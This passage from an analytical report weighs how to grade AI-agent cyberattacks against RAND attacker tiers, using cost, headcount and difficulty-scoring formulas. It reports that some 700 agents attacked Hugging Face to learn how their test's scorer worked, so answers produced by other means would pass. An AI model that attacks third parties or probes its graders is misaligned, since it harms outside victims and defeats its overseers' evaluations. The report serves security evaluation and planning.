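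Hugging Face could not have chosen a category from its own logs. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. In a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it later inferred that the aim was to steal test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

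### Counting 700 agents

An obvious way to grade the attack is to count each agent as a person. Seven hundred agents working for three days would then count as 2,100 person-days.

An OC3 operation, with ten people working for an assumed six months (125 working days), takes 1,250 person-days. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year (250 working days), takes 25,000. The attack would then be 1.7 times the size of an OC3 operation and 8 per cent of the size of an OC4 operation.

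Small changes in the assumptions give very different answers. The attack began early on 11 July, and many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, so three days each is an upper limit. Agents also don't stop after an eight-hour workday, and may work faster than people.

| Assumption | Equivalent person-days | Compared with OC3 | Compared with OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day each, one agent-day equals one person-day | 700 | 0.6 times | 3% |
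| 3 days each, one agent-day equals one person-day | 2,100 | 1.7 times | 8% |
| 3 days each, 24 hours a day | 6,300 | 5 times | 25% |
| 3 days each, 24 hours a day, 10 times human speed | 63,000 | 50 times | 250% |

The tenfold speed is invented, but no published figure rules it out. The count could therefore equal anything from about half an OC3 operation to more than two OC4 operations. Headcount alone gives a different answer, since 700 is closer to OC5's 1,000 people than to OC4's 100.

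The comparison would fail even with better data, because adding copies of a model does not have the same effect as adding people. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a network, and their attempts are independent, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of 700 agents succeeds. But if there is a 40 per cent chance that the only way in depends on something the model always overlooks, no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 60 per cent. One person with different training might still find the way in.

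In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents shared an error of this kind. Their tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and they had worked out how to produce the required answers by other means. They assumed that the automatic scorer would read their records and reject those answers, and hundreds of agents attacked the company to learn about this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

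Their work also overlapped. One agent that coordinated many of the others reported "too many duplicate efforts". Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, or roughly 25 for each of the 700 agents, though it may have missed some. The wider group of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, some about other projects.

Having many agents still helped. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. It would be harder to find people willing to do that in a human team. Nobody knows how many human attackers the 700 agents are equivalent to.

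A formula in *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, a report from a 2023 research fellowship, shows what goes wrong if we assume a fixed conversion:

time needed = hours of human work / (number of agents × speed × share of effort spent on the attack)

The report estimates that a major attack by a state-linked group takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled work. It puts the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which reached several US government departments, at about 64,000 hours, assuming 200 hackers each worked the equivalent of eight 40-hour weeks. Both figures are rough guesses. For 700 agents working full time at human speed, the formula gives about 14 hours for the 10,000-hour attack and about 91 hours for SolarWinds.

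The formula does not show that the Hugging Face agents came close to a second SolarWinds. They had a different aim, and the formula assumes that agents have human-like skills and can divide the work perfectly. In practice, attackers cannot search a network until one of them has got into it, no matter how many there are.

Agents are also cheap to add. At $85 each, 700 runs of 100 million tokens would cost about $60,000, well within OC3's budget. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, they would cost $833 at AISI's price of $1.19 per run, which is within OC1's budget. The actual cost of the Hugging Face agents is not public, and they may have used far more computing. Still, 1,000 agents are weaker evidence of how much an attacker wants a target than 1,000 specialists assigned to it by a state, because starting the agents may only take a change to a settings file.

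### What a list of techniques misses

The study by Guru and colleagues suggests that grading an attack by its techniques instead of by headcount would miss what matters most. They mapped the activity of the 832 banned accounts from the previous section onto MITRE ATT&CK and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm.

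GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. The median account used 16 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in risk score.

According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack and chose the next move as conditions changed. ATT&CK had entries for all 13,873 actions in the study but none for this kind of coordination.

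The accounts' technical skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28). This result needs some caution because Claude graded skill from the accounts' prompts and use of tools, so an expert who delegates everything to an agent in a few plain sentences could look like a beginner.

The conclusion about coordination also depends heavily on one campaign and on a risk score that Anthropic designed. The narrower point is better supported. Two attackers can have almost the same list of techniques even though one follows the model's advice by hand and the other lets an agent run most of the attack. Classifying attackers by that list would put these two in the same category.

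### Human tiers or a separate grade

One option is to keep RAND's categories and describe an agent as, for example, "comparable to OC3". Security plans already use these categories, so a developer can use the label to decide which level of protection to consider. But testing the comparison requires human teams to attempt the same task, which can cost millions of dollars. Without them, "comparable" is an expert's guess. Parts of the categories also may not apply to an agent. OC3 covers bribed or disgruntled employees as well as hackers, and OC4 includes a state's legal powers.

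The alternative is to grade an agent by the targets it can defeat, what each attempt costs and how often it succeeds. Evaluators can measure all three without hiring a team of professionals as large as a crime syndicate's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* partly does this. It found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones.

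That finding is hard to compare with OpenAI's assessment of Astra because there is no common measure for "hardened". OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because it broke into a browser and an operating system that OpenAI called hardened. The two assessments may still be compatible, since Irregular's "fully hardened" could be a higher standard.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a middle course, in which evaluators score a whole attack by how difficult it would be for people. They rate each step for skills such as finding flaws, deceiving people and staying hidden, then combine the steps:

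attack score = planning score / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps. The exponentials make the hardest steps count most, so twenty easy steps do not add up to an expert-level attack. Planning, which includes coordination, adds at most two points to a scale that usually runs from 0 to 10. Irregular calls this its current best estimate. Anthropic's findings suggest that coordination may deserve more weight, although Anthropic scored risk and Irregular scores difficulty.

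Irregular's worked example also shows why a difficulty score cannot replace an attacker tier. Its scenario scored 5.4 and was based on the published methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Irregular classes that score as medium and within reach of an experienced researcher. An intelligence service at OC4 or OC5 can thus run an attack of only medium difficulty, so an agent does not match the service just by repeating that attack.

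There is a stronger case for grading an agent by target, cost and reliability than by human tier, because that grade records what evaluators observed. Evaluators can then add an equivalent human tier for people who need one, as long as it applies only to what they tested. A useful statement might read: "In 20 attempts on a monitored network of 50 machines, the agent reached the database 9 times, at $400 per attempt. Defenders removed it within a day in 16 attempts. Three teams of experienced professionals had a week each, and two succeeded. We have not tested attacks that involve deceiving staff." A security planner could reasonably treat this agent as an OC3 attacker for breaking in and as a weaker one for staying hidden.

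The statement would also need a date. UK AISI recorded 3 completions for Mythos Preview in April and 6 in May, under the same model name. By July, AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests.
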